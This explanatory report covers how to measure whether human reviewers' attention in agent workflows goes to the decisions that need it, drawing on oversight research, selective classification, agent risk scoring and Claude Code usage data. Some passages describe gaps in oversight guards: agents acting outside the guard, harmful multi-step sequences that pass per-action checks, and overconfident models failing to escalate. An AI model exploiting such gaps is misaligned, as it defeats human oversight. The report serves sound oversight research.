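# Measuring whether people's attention in AI-assisted work goes to the decisions that need human judgment

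## What does it mean for human attention to go where it is needed?

In a semi-autonomous workflow, an AI system acts mostly on its own while people approve, monitor, interrupt or review what it does. The system is usually an agent, which is software that runs on a language model, plans steps towards a goal, and carries them out by searching files, running programs, sending messages or making payments. Programming is the most familiar case. A developer describes a change, the agent edits the code and runs the tests, and the developer steps in now and then. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Agents also do many kinds of work outside programming. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has case studies of agents that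 screen job applicants, run a payroll and fill in security questionnaires.

The usual plan for AI-assisted work is for the machine to handle the routine bulk of it and for people to handle the judgment calls, the exceptions and the high-stakes moments. But people have limited attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attention is now the bottleneck for agent output at the company, and IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. To find out whether the plan is working, an organisation has to know which decisions needed a person, where people's attention went, and how far the two overlap.

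### Before, during and after the action

A reviewer here is anyone whose job includes checking, approving, correcting or stopping what the AI does. A reviewer can be in one of three positions.

The first is before the action, when the agent proposes something and waits for permission. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, reads files freely but by default needs a person's approval to modify a file, run a command or contact another machine over the network. The second is during the action, when the person watches the agent work and can interrupt or take over. The third is after the action, when the person reviews the finished work or a sample of it. The reviewer can correct mistakes, sometimes undo them, and tighten the agent's permissions for next time, but cannot prevent the original action.

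Real deployments mix these. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from tightest to loosest. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant points, such as writing to a database, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. At the third, only failures or critical steps need approval, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, the agent needs no approval, and any check happens in a later audit.

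The three places require different kinds of attention. An approval request tells the person when to look, but someone who monitors gets no prompt and has to keep looking. Someone who reviews afterwards chooses what to open, and may choose badly. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, argues that oversight matters most while a system is running, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. This includes both approving and monitoring. The person also needs enough time to react and an interface that helps, as the EDPS explains for self-driving cars.

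### Judgment calls, exceptions and high stakes

People tend to run these three together, and they shouldn't.

A **judgment call** is a decision with more than one defensible answer, where the choice depends on the values, priors or experience of whoever makes it. Suppose a recruiter has one interview slot left for two applicants, one with the better degree and the other with ten years in a related trade. Sensible recruiters will disagree about whom to interview, and probably no later fact would prove either choice wrong.

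An **exception** is a case that a system was not designed or trained to handle. The EDPS gives the example of software that checks eligibility for welfare benefits. A claimant's income records may conflict with the income they declared, or their hardship may be undocumented. The software should pass such cases to a person, which is called escalation, but the EDPS warns against assuming that it will. A system can register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody gave it a way to hand the case over.

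A **high-stakes decision** is one where a mistake would cause large or irreversible harm. Permanently deleting a company's customer records is a plain example.

A decision can belong to any one of these kinds without belonging to the others:

| Decision | Judgment call? | Exception? | High-stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the monthly payroll to the bank | No | No | Yes |
| Choosing the tone of a reply to a mild complaint | Yes | No | No |
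| Accepting a delivery route twice the usual length | No | Yes | No |
| Deciding a benefit claim with conflicting income records | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The payroll row comes from another of IMDA's case studies, an agent at the Hong Kong company Terminal 3. The job recurs every month and the right figures can be worked out by arithmetic, but the stakes are high because it involves everyone's salary and bank details. The delivery route is also IMDA's example, of atypical behaviour that might call for approval, though an unusual route would most likely just use some extra petrol.

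The share of decisions that went to a human is a poor measure by itself, because it could look good even if an organisation sent every mild complaint to a person and let the payroll through unseen. Different kinds of decision also need different measures, since a payroll error can be compared with a correct answer, which a judgment call doesn't have.

### Presence, attention and effective judgment

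Even when the right decision reaches a person, they may fail to be present, to pay attention, or to exercise effective judgment. A person is present if they hold the position and perform the required step. They pay attention if they take in the case itself. They exercise effective judgment if they reach a sound decision and that decision takes effect.

A click on "approve" shows only that someone was present. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in the control rooms of process plants. Managers' classic method of making operators attend to a steady system was to have them keep a log, but this didn't work reliably, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the same objection to the now-standard advice to keep a "human in the loop",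 since an overseer's presence does not guarantee reliable oversight. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

Attention is not enough either. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and ask what has to hold for a person to reduce one. They arrive at four conditions:

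- **Causal power.** The person can actually change the system or its effects. A mere observer cannot, and neither can someone with a stop button that is out of order.
- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about the situation to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** They can choose an action and follow through, which includes being able to keep their mind on the job. Someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles on an uneventful shift may fail here through no fault of their own.
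- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk. A bored or conflicted reviewer may not, and a prejudiced one may add to it.

The first condition was not met in Britain in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Its members could not have changed the grades, however carefully they studied them.

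Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different amounts of knowledge and power. That seems right as philosophy, but it leaves the four conditions as a checklist of what can go wrong, and someone still has to find a way to measure each. The EDPS helps somewhat by distinguishing "meaningful" from "effective", which Sterz and colleagues treat as synonyms. It uses "meaningful" for active involvement that improves decisions and is not a mere formality, and "effective" for involvement with a tangible good effect on outcomes. Researchers can therefore look for signs that the reviewer is involved or for better outcomes, and a workplace might well show plenty of involvement with little improvement in outcomes.

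### Why attention fails

Two well-studied weaknesses come up whenever people supervise machines.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The standard definition, from Mosier and colleagues (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software), covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine failed to detect it. In a commission error, they follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment on commission errors in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggested scores. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Having a professional look directly at the image was therefore not enough to prevent the errors. It is less clear how much of this carries over to ordinary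 practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the evidence for harm from reliance on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

The **vigilance decrement** is the decline in detecting rare events as a watching task goes on. Research on it began with Norman Mackworth's laboratory experiments, published in 1948, in which people watched or listened for occasional brief signals. Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace the research since then in *The vigilance decrement*. Mackworth found a robust drop in detection after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the drop. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a memo telling staff to be careful may not reduce missed errors. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026),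 in *Advances in vigilance research*, consider the decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though psychologists still disagree about its cause. Watchers may get worse at telling signals from non-signals, become more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or stop looking for a while.

The vigilance research applies most directly to monitoring. An approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it, so a reviewer can't miss it the way a watcher can miss a flicker on a dial, though they can still miss a problem in it. Automation bias can affect people in all three positions, even in the first minute of a shift.

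Bainbridge's 1983 paper explains why these weaknesses persist as the machines improve. It argues that designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, plus watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but skills fade without use, and people retrieve knowledge easily only if they retrieve it often. It also requires knowing what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to find this out, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Because an emergency means something unusual has gone wrong, the operator needs to be more skilled than average, yet lack of practice has made them less skilled.

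Automation therefore leaves people the hardest cases and gives them less practice at handling such cases. Bainbridge added that the first automated plants might be relying on operators who had learned their skills through manual control, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might then need the greatest investment in training.

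Bainbridge's argument was about industrial control and rested on examples, not an experiment. The best-known modern figure supporting it comes from colonoscopy. After doctors began routinely using AI to spot adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer), their detection rate in procedures without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this only as a signal, because it comes from one before-and-after comparison and something else may have changed in the meantime. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, but theirs is a position paper that draws mostly on studies of other tools.

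Bainbridge's own text contains a possible reply, which is that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Reviewers of AI agents may face requests all day, but whether that counts as practice presumably depends on what they do with each one. Working through a difficult refund maintains a reviewer's skill, but just clicking "approve" probably doesn't.

### Two ways for attention to go wrong

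People's attention can go where it isn't needed, as when a reviewer reads through a hundred harmless file edits or redoes a calculation that the machine got right. As an example, Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which adding a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Attention can also be missing where it is needed. This can happen in two ways, which need different fixes. The case may never reach a person, because the agent had permission to act alone or failed to escalate. Or it may reach a person who approves it without examining it, because of fatigue, time pressure or trust in the machine. This is called routine approval, or rubber-stamping. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational for people to turn to other tasks when a system performs reliably. But people who do so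 aren't watching when it fails.

The two failures are linked because a reviewer's time is limited, and time spent on harmless cases leaves less for harmful ones. Both differ from deciding wrongly after a careful review. A reviewer can study a correct proposal closely, reject it out of distrust or overconfidence, and still get a perfect score on a measure of attention alone.

### The example: 1,000 actions a day

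Simple arithmetic on one hypothetical case helps in comparing the measures. An agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, of which 20 are bad and need a person to stop them. One reviewer has two hours a day to check the actions.

An action is "bad" if anyone who examined it properly would want to stop it. Judgment calls, where competent people would disagree, are not among the 20 and need separate treatment.

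If the reviewer spreads two hours evenly across the 1,000 actions, each gets 7.2 seconds, which is enough to read a line or two and click. The 20 bad actions would get 144 seconds in total, and the other 117 minutes or so would go to actions that were fine without review. If the reviewer instead takes three minutes to look at each action properly, they can cover 40 a day. A random 40 would include 0.8 bad actions on average, so about 19 bad ones would go through unreviewed. If the reviewer knew which 20 were bad, they could spend six minutes on each.

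The rarity of bad actions can itself make them harder to catch. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The larger disk appeared in anywhere from 2% to 36% of trials, and people caught a greater share of them when they were more common, though they also raised more false alarms. The reviewer in the example is at the bottom of that range, with 20 bad actions in 1,000, or 2%.

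An activity log from this workplace might show that a named person approved 1,000 actions within the allotted two hours. That record would be consistent with a reviewer who skimmed everything, one who studied 40 actions and approved the other 960 without scrutiny, or one who clicked through the whole queue without paying attention. The log also wouldn't identify the 20 bad actions. The example assumes that number, but a real organisation has to estimate it.

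## How can one tell which decisions need a person?

Without a list of the 20 bad actions in the example, a timesheet can't show whether two hours went to them or to the other 980. Measuring whether attention is well placed therefore requires labelling each decision by how much it needs a person.

Five things bear on whether a decision needs a person: how likely the AI is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, whether the mistake could be undone, how unfamiliar the case is, and whether reasonable people would disagree about the answer. Published rules of thumb use similar lists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends approval for every irreversible action, including sending an email or making a purchase, and closer scrutiny for anything the agent has not done before in that context. This is a reasonable place to start, but it would require approval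 for a $3 purchase as well as a $30,000 one.

Most of the five reduce to two quantities, the chance of error and the size of the loss. Reversibility affects the loss, because a mistake that takes a minute to undo wastes about a minute if someone notices it in time. Novelty affects the chance of error, or at least how far to trust an estimate of it, since a good record on familiar cases is weak evidence about a strange one. Disagreement doesn't reduce to either quantity, because a judgment call has no agreed wrong answer, so it can't be given a chance of error. Judgment calls need their own label, and the arithmetic below leaves them out.

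### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Let q be the reviewer's expected catch rate, the chance that a reviewer who is shown a wrong action notices and stops it. Let c be the cost of the review.

Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the organisation pays c, and a wrong action still gets through with probability p(1 − q), so the expected cost is c + p(1 − q)L. The review is the cheaper option when c + p(1 − q)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

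p × q × L > c

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves an equivalent rule, in different notation, for software that reads invoices and bank statements. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) assume the person is always right and derive a simpler version, in which an agent should act alone only if its chance of being correct is at least 1 − c/L.

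If p = 0.02, matching the 20 bad actions in 1,000, L = $5,000, and c = $2, roughly three minutes of someone paid $40 an hour, then a reviewer who catches half of the wrong actions saves $50 per review on average. A reviewer who catches only 2% of them saves $2, just enough to cover the cost of the review. The action is equally dangerous in both cases, so whether it is worth sending to a person depends partly on how well that person reviews.

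The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a good action. If they sometimes do, that loss should be added to c on the right-hand side, and Lonkar recommends recording needless changes to correct outputs as a separate outcome. The cost c isn't really fixed either. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person, so answering one agent's question keeps the others waiting. They prove that no method of ranking questions that considers each agent separately is optimal, because the right order depends on everything else in the queue.

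Limited time is the bigger complication. At q = 0.5, reviewing all 1,000 actions would be worthwhile, but it would take 50 hours and the reviewer has two. The organisation therefore has to rank actions by value per minute of review, pqL/c, and review the top 40. Forty random reviews would save $2,000 on average. If a score could place 10 of the 20 bad actions among the top 40, p for those 40 would be 0.25, each review would save $625 on average, and the same two hours would save $25,000.

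The ranking shouldn't use risk alone. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, built a test set of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. They ranked the answers for review by risk alone and by risk times fixability times impact. When only 20% of the answers could be reviewed, the first ranking left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed and the second left 60.0%. But after the possible repairs, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained uncorrected under the first ranking and 71.6% under the second, which had picked more errors that the evidence could settle.

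That test used fixed rules to repair errors, so it provides no evidence about human reviewers. When Park and colleagues weighted the remaining errors by severity, the second ranking did worse than ranking by risk, because some of the worst errors were hard to fix and ended up low in the queue. A reviewer who can block an agent's action doesn't have to fix it, so for agents the chance of noticing a problem probably matters more than the chance of repairing it.

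### From a risk score to a threshold

To apply the formula, someone needs an estimate of p for each action, and in practice that usually means a risk score from software. The theory of what to do with such a score is **selective classification**. It began with programs that sort things into categories, such as printed characters, and that may decline to answer. Applied to an agent, it works like this:

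1. The system gives each proposed action a risk score.
2. The organisation sets a threshold. Actions that score below it go ahead, and the rest go to a person.
3. *Coverage* is the share of actions that go ahead without a person. (High coverage therefore means little human review, which is easy to get backwards.)
4. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the actions that went ahead.
5. Moving the threshold from one end of the scale to the other, and plotting selective risk against coverage, gives the *risk–coverage curve*.

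*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) sets out these definitions and traces the idea to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. The 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, gives the best rule for declining. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* restates it, the program should decline whenever its expected loss from answering exceeds the penalty for declining. This is the formula above with q set to 1.

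In the running example, a system that escalates nothing has 100% coverage and a selective risk of 2%. If it escalates the 40 highest-scoring actions and these include 10 of the bad ones, coverage falls to 96% and selective risk to about 1%, because 10 of the remaining 960 actions are bad.

The area under the curve is the average selective risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. A score that ranked the actions at random would leave the risk at 2% at every threshold, for an area of 0.02. A perfect ranking would keep the risk at zero until coverage passed 98%, for an area of about 0.0002. The area depends heavily on the proportion of bad cases in the set, so it makes little sense to compare areas from sets where that proportion differs.

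The curve has to come from data. Lonkar points out that a stricter threshold always lowers coverage but need not lower the risk, which depends on whether the score tracks errors. Even a sample with no errors can mislead if it is too small. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, an organisation would need about 2,995 independent cases without a single error. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, for one common family of classifiers, there are data on which the only way to guarantee zero errors is to decline every case.

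*Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities are estimated with error, as they always are in practice. But many errors in the score are harmless. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) shows that an error does no harm unless a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the true probability. In its example, a software test fails at Mozilla, which could mean that a change broke something or that the test is flaky. Ignoring a real break wastes two hours, withdrawing a good change wastes one hour, and asking a person takes 15 minutes either way. If b is the probability of a real break, ignoring the failure wastes 2b hours on average and withdrawing the change wastes 1 − b hours. Asking a person takes the least time on average when b is between 0.125 and 0.75, so estimating b as 0.3 when it is really 0.5 doesn't change the decision.

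That example has two thresholds. Above the upper one, such as when the system is 90% sure that a change broke something, it can withdraw the change without asking anyone. The cases that most need a person are the uncertain ones between the two thresholds, at least where stopping the action does little harm.

### When the person may be wrong too

Chow's rule gives declining a fixed penalty, as if whoever takes over did equally well on every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that penalty with the person's expected error and called this **learning to defer**. They give the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass these to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. It should also pass on more of the cases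 that the doctor knows well.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all mistakes count equally and consulting the expert is free, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. An organisation can add a fee for the expert's time to this comparison. The paper also shows why training a model first and adding a confidence threshold afterwards can fail. A model with limited capacity may spread it over every kind of case and do none of them well, when it could have specialised in the cases the expert gets wrong.

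This is the same idea as letting q vary from case to case, except that in learning to defer the person decides from scratch, whereas a reviewer of an agent usually sees the agent's proposal first. Automation bias may then lower the catch rate below what the reviewer's unaided accuracy would suggest. The catch rate can also change over a day. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability falls as cases pile up. The evidence for learning to defer comes largely from simulated experts. Madras and colleagues tested it on partly synthetic data because real human decisions were hard to obtain.

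Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, applied similar reasoning within a single case. They divided the peer review of research papers into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, had a language model score all ten, and asked which ones a human should score as well. The best ones to choose were those that mattered to the final rating and on which human scores varied in ways the AI's scores didn't match. A large gap between AI and human scores was not a good reason to ask a human, because if the AI always scores one point too high, one can subtract a point. Three well-chosen aspects predicted a paper's rating about as well as all ten. However, a language model extracted the human scores from old reviews, so no reviewer actually worked this way.

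### Scoring a million actions

The largest attempt to label what agents do is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public developer interface. A tool call is a single step in which an agent uses a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant there would be no consequences if something went wrong, and 10 meant there could be substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant it seemed to be operating independently.

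The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Most groups were low-risk. Fixing bugs in live web applications had an average risk score of 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records had an average of 4.4. Claude judged 0.8% of the calls irreversible.

If that share held in the running example, 8 of the 1,000 daily actions would be irreversible, and one reviewer could study all of them in 24 minutes. But those 8 might not be the actions that most need a person. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and most such emails are harmless. A reversible mistake can do damage for weeks if nobody notices it.

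The labels have other limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges:

- The scores work for comparing actions with each other. A 4 has no fixed meaning by itself.
- Claude judged each call in isolation, so the scores miss harm that builds up over several steps.
- Claude produced the labels, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking them against the underlying data.
- The researchers couldn't tell real use from tests. They suspect that many of the riskiest groups were security exercises.

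The risk score also concerns what would happen if something went wrong, so it is closer to L than to p. If an organisation sent its highest-scoring actions to a person, many of them might be dangerous work that its agent almost always gets right.

### Do reviewers agree on what is risky?

Turan took the opposite approach, with a small set labelled by hand. It has 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, chosen to be difficult. Some look alarming but are harmless, and others hide a destructive command in encoded text. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and gave each possible outcome a cost:

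| Turan's label | Cost if it runs unreviewed | Cost if it goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

A missed danger is far worse than a false alarm, which implies thresholds like those above. If an action is either safe or should be blocked, escalating it has a lower expected loss once the chance that it should be blocked passes 2%.

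Turan then tested a guard, a program that decides which actions to escalate. It scored the clear cases by fixed rules and the rest with Haiku, a small Claude model. The policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate nearly everything. To stop every dangerous action, the guard had to escalate about 100% of the safe ones too.

Much of that result comes from the mix of actions in the set and the costs assigned. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, so escalating every action costs 0.58 per action, compared with 14.48 for letting them all run. In a workplace with 980 safe actions and 20 that should be blocked, both policies would cost exactly 1 per action under the same cost table. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme cost ratio would change the outcome.

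The guard's area under the risk–coverage curve was 0.374. With this many dangerous actions, a random ranking would get about 0.66 and a perfect one about 0.30, so the guard evidently ranked most of the actions fairly well. But a few dangerous actions scored as low as the harmless ones.

These results all assume Turan's labels are correct. To see how far others might disagree, Turan had a language model label the set in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (κ), was 0.52. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two reviewers who each call 90% of actions safe would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. Fleiss' kappa is a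 version for more than two reviewers.

The cautious and compliance roles agreed fairly well, at 0.71, but the pragmatic role reached only 0.42 and 0.47 with the other two. It called 87 actions safe, while the cautious role called 45 safe. The roles were AI personas that Turan had told to differ in temperament, so some of the disagreement was built in. The results show that labels shift a good deal with appetite for risk, but real reviewers could agree more or less than these personas did.

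Disagreement also has several possible causes. Lonkar lists a labeller's mistake, ambiguous evidence, unclear labelling instructions and contradictions in the source document, and recommends keeping the original labels alongside the final one. That list should also include the differences in values behind judgment calls. Better instructions can resolve some of the disagreements that don't come from differing values. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran its risk classifier repeatedly on the same cases and found that when a case passed six times and failed four, the written policy was usually too vague.

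### What the score misses

Every method here starts from an estimate of risk, so a system will not escalate a risky decision that it wrongly rates as safe. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on predicting recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers used these choices to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Some errors were hidden by the averages. GPT-5-mini's estimate was 80% overall, close to the true 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high on one group of online comments.

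The models also differed in how sure they had to be before acting. One acted more often than not once its accuracy passed about 53%, while two others would still have escalated most cases at 100%. Telling a model the costs and letting it reason helped, raising GPT-5-mini's share of correct escalation decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. But in that test the model also received an accurate hint about how reliable its prediction was, which an agent at work rarely gets.

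Turan describes two further gaps. An agent may be able to use its tools without going through the guard, so the guard never scores the action. A sequence of actions may also be harmful even though each step is harmless, as when an agent reads a password, writes it to a file and then publishes the file. A guard that scores one action at a time could allow all three steps.

Such errors are hard to find afterwards, because a dangerous action with a low score goes ahead without review and leaves the same record as a safe one. It won't appear in a log of escalated cases, so someone has to check a sample of the unreviewed cases.

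## Where does people's attention go, according to usage records?

Once an organisation has labelled its cases, including a sample of the ones nobody reviewed, it can compare the labels with a record of how its reviewers spent their time. The simplest measure is the share of human time that went to each type of case. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how common each type is. A reviewer who spends 10% of the day on payments is giving them little time if they make up half of all cases, but a lot if they make up 1%.

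### Lift, recall and precision

**Lift** is the share of human time spent on cases that need a person, divided by those cases' share of all cases. The division corrects for how common these cases are. A lift of 1 means they got the same time per case as the average across all cases, and a lift of 5 means they got five times as much. Marketers have long used lift to check whether a model finds likely customers better than a random mailing would. But it is not an established measure of human oversight, so there is no agreed value that counts as good.

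Two more measures, borrowed from research on search engines, describe the escalations. **Escalation recall** is the share of cases needing a person that reached one. **Escalation precision** is the share of escalated cases that needed a person.

In the running example, a reviewer who spreads the two hours evenly over all 1,000 actions gives each one 7.2 seconds, so the 20 bad actions get 2% of the time and the lift is 1. Suppose the reviewer instead uses a risk score to choose 60 actions, 16 of them bad, and spends 120 seconds on each. Recall is 16/20, or 80%, and precision is 16/60, or about 27%. The bad actions now get about 27% of the reviewer's time but are still 2% of all actions, so the lift is about 13.

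| How the reviewer spends two hours | Time per reviewed action | Recall | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 7.2 seconds | 100% | 2% | 1 |
| 40 actions at random (on average) | 180 seconds | 4% | 2% | 1 |
| 60 escalated actions, 16 of them bad | 120 seconds | 80% | 27% | 13 |
| Exactly the 20 bad actions | 360 seconds | 100% | 100% | 50 |

The first row has perfect recall because a person sees every bad action, though only for seven seconds. Lift can mislead in the opposite direction. A system that escalated only one action, which happened to be bad, would have a lift of 50 but a recall of 5%. The maximum lift also depends on how common bad actions are. It is 50 here because 2% of the actions are bad, but it would be 2 if half of them were. Lift is therefore not a fair way to compare workplaces with very different rates of bad actions.

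The table assumes that the reviewer spends equal time on every escalated action. If the 16 bad actions look ordinary and get a minute each, while the 44 harmless ones take up the rest of the two hours, recall and precision stay the same but the lift falls to about 7. To notice this, an organisation needs to know how long the reviewer spent on each case as well as which cases it escalated. Even an equal split gives each action only 120 seconds, less than the three minutes that a proper look takes in the example.

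Precision is fairly easy to measure, since someone has already looked at the escalated cases. Measuring recall takes much more work because it depends on the cases nobody looked at. In the third row, 4 of the 940 actions that went ahead were bad. Checking a random 100 of the 940 would take five hours at three minutes each, and would have about a 64% chance of finding none of the four bad ones. An organisation would have to combine checks from many days to get a usable estimate.

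### How many agents can one person look after?

Researchers who study how people work with robots took up a related problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted to know how many robots one person could run at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from **neglect time** (NT), which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops paying attention to it. They set this against **interaction time**, which is how long the person needs to get the robot going again. They preferred the term "interaction effort" (IE), because most of it is thinking and no stopwatch can capture that. One robot takes up IE/(IE + NT) of a person's time, and the **fan-out**, the number of robots that the person can run, is the inverse:

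fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

An agent that needs one minute of instruction and then works for nine minutes takes a tenth of someone's time, so the fan-out is 10. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect tolerance in the same way, to work out how a person could use the time a robot left free.

Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), first tried placing a robot at random, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. These times were much longer than any in real use, where videos showed users redirecting robots they saw heading for a dead end, or setting short goals because they didn't trust the robots with long ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to *activity time*, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets another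 command, and redefined fan-out as activity time divided by interaction time.

The researchers then measured fan-out directly, by giving each user far more simulated robots than anyone could handle and counting how many were active on average. Dividing the time a robot runs per command by fan-out gives the interaction time. If robots run for five minutes per command and ten are active on average, each command takes about half a minute of the user's attention.

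A log of agent sessions contains most of the data needed to calculate fan-out, but fan-out only measures how many agents a person can keep busy, and a busy agent may be doing the wrong thing. Olsen and Goodrich noticed this problem with robots, which can approach a target quickly while driving into a cul-de-sac. They also pointed out that making a robot slower can increase its neglect time. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, objected that the formula assumes ideal switching between robots and ignores false alarms. With agents, each needless escalation is a false alarm, so low escalation precision reduces the number of agents one person can handle.

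Olsen and Goodrich compared three ways to choose which robot gets attention next. The software can show each robot in turn, as a security system cycles through its cameras, but a fast intruder may slip past while the guard is looking at another screen. The person can choose, which takes longer as the number of robots grows. Or the software can rank the robots by need, which works only if the ranking is good. If it ranks them by lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel will keep coming first, even when it would be best to abandon it. All three methods might keep the same number of robots moving, but they would produce very different lifts.

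### What experience changes

The best public records of how people divide their attention come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's February 2026 study, the source of the million scored tool calls, also measured turn length in complete Claude Code sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so its length is close to Olsen and Wood's activity time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

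By default, Claude Code asks permission for each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets the records as showing that people move from approving each step to monitoring, and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible and fits the company's data on its own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are watching more closely. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. A turn that runs without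 approval prompts probably also contains more work, so there are more occasions to interrupt it. Someone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months is an unusually heavy user and may have differed from the others from the start.

The reasons for stopping say more about what kinds of case reach a person. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by people and 500,000 turns that Claude ended itself. The most common reasons were:

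| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it something it didn't know | 32% |
| To collect test output or other details about a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
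| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a third of Claude's stops offered a choice between approaches, which is often a judgment call. Another 12% asked for a password or access, which requires a person but hardly any judgment, so counting every stop as oversight would overstate how much judgment people exercised. When people interrupted Claude, about a third of the interruptions added context or corrected it, while a sixth were about Claude's speed or its doing too much.

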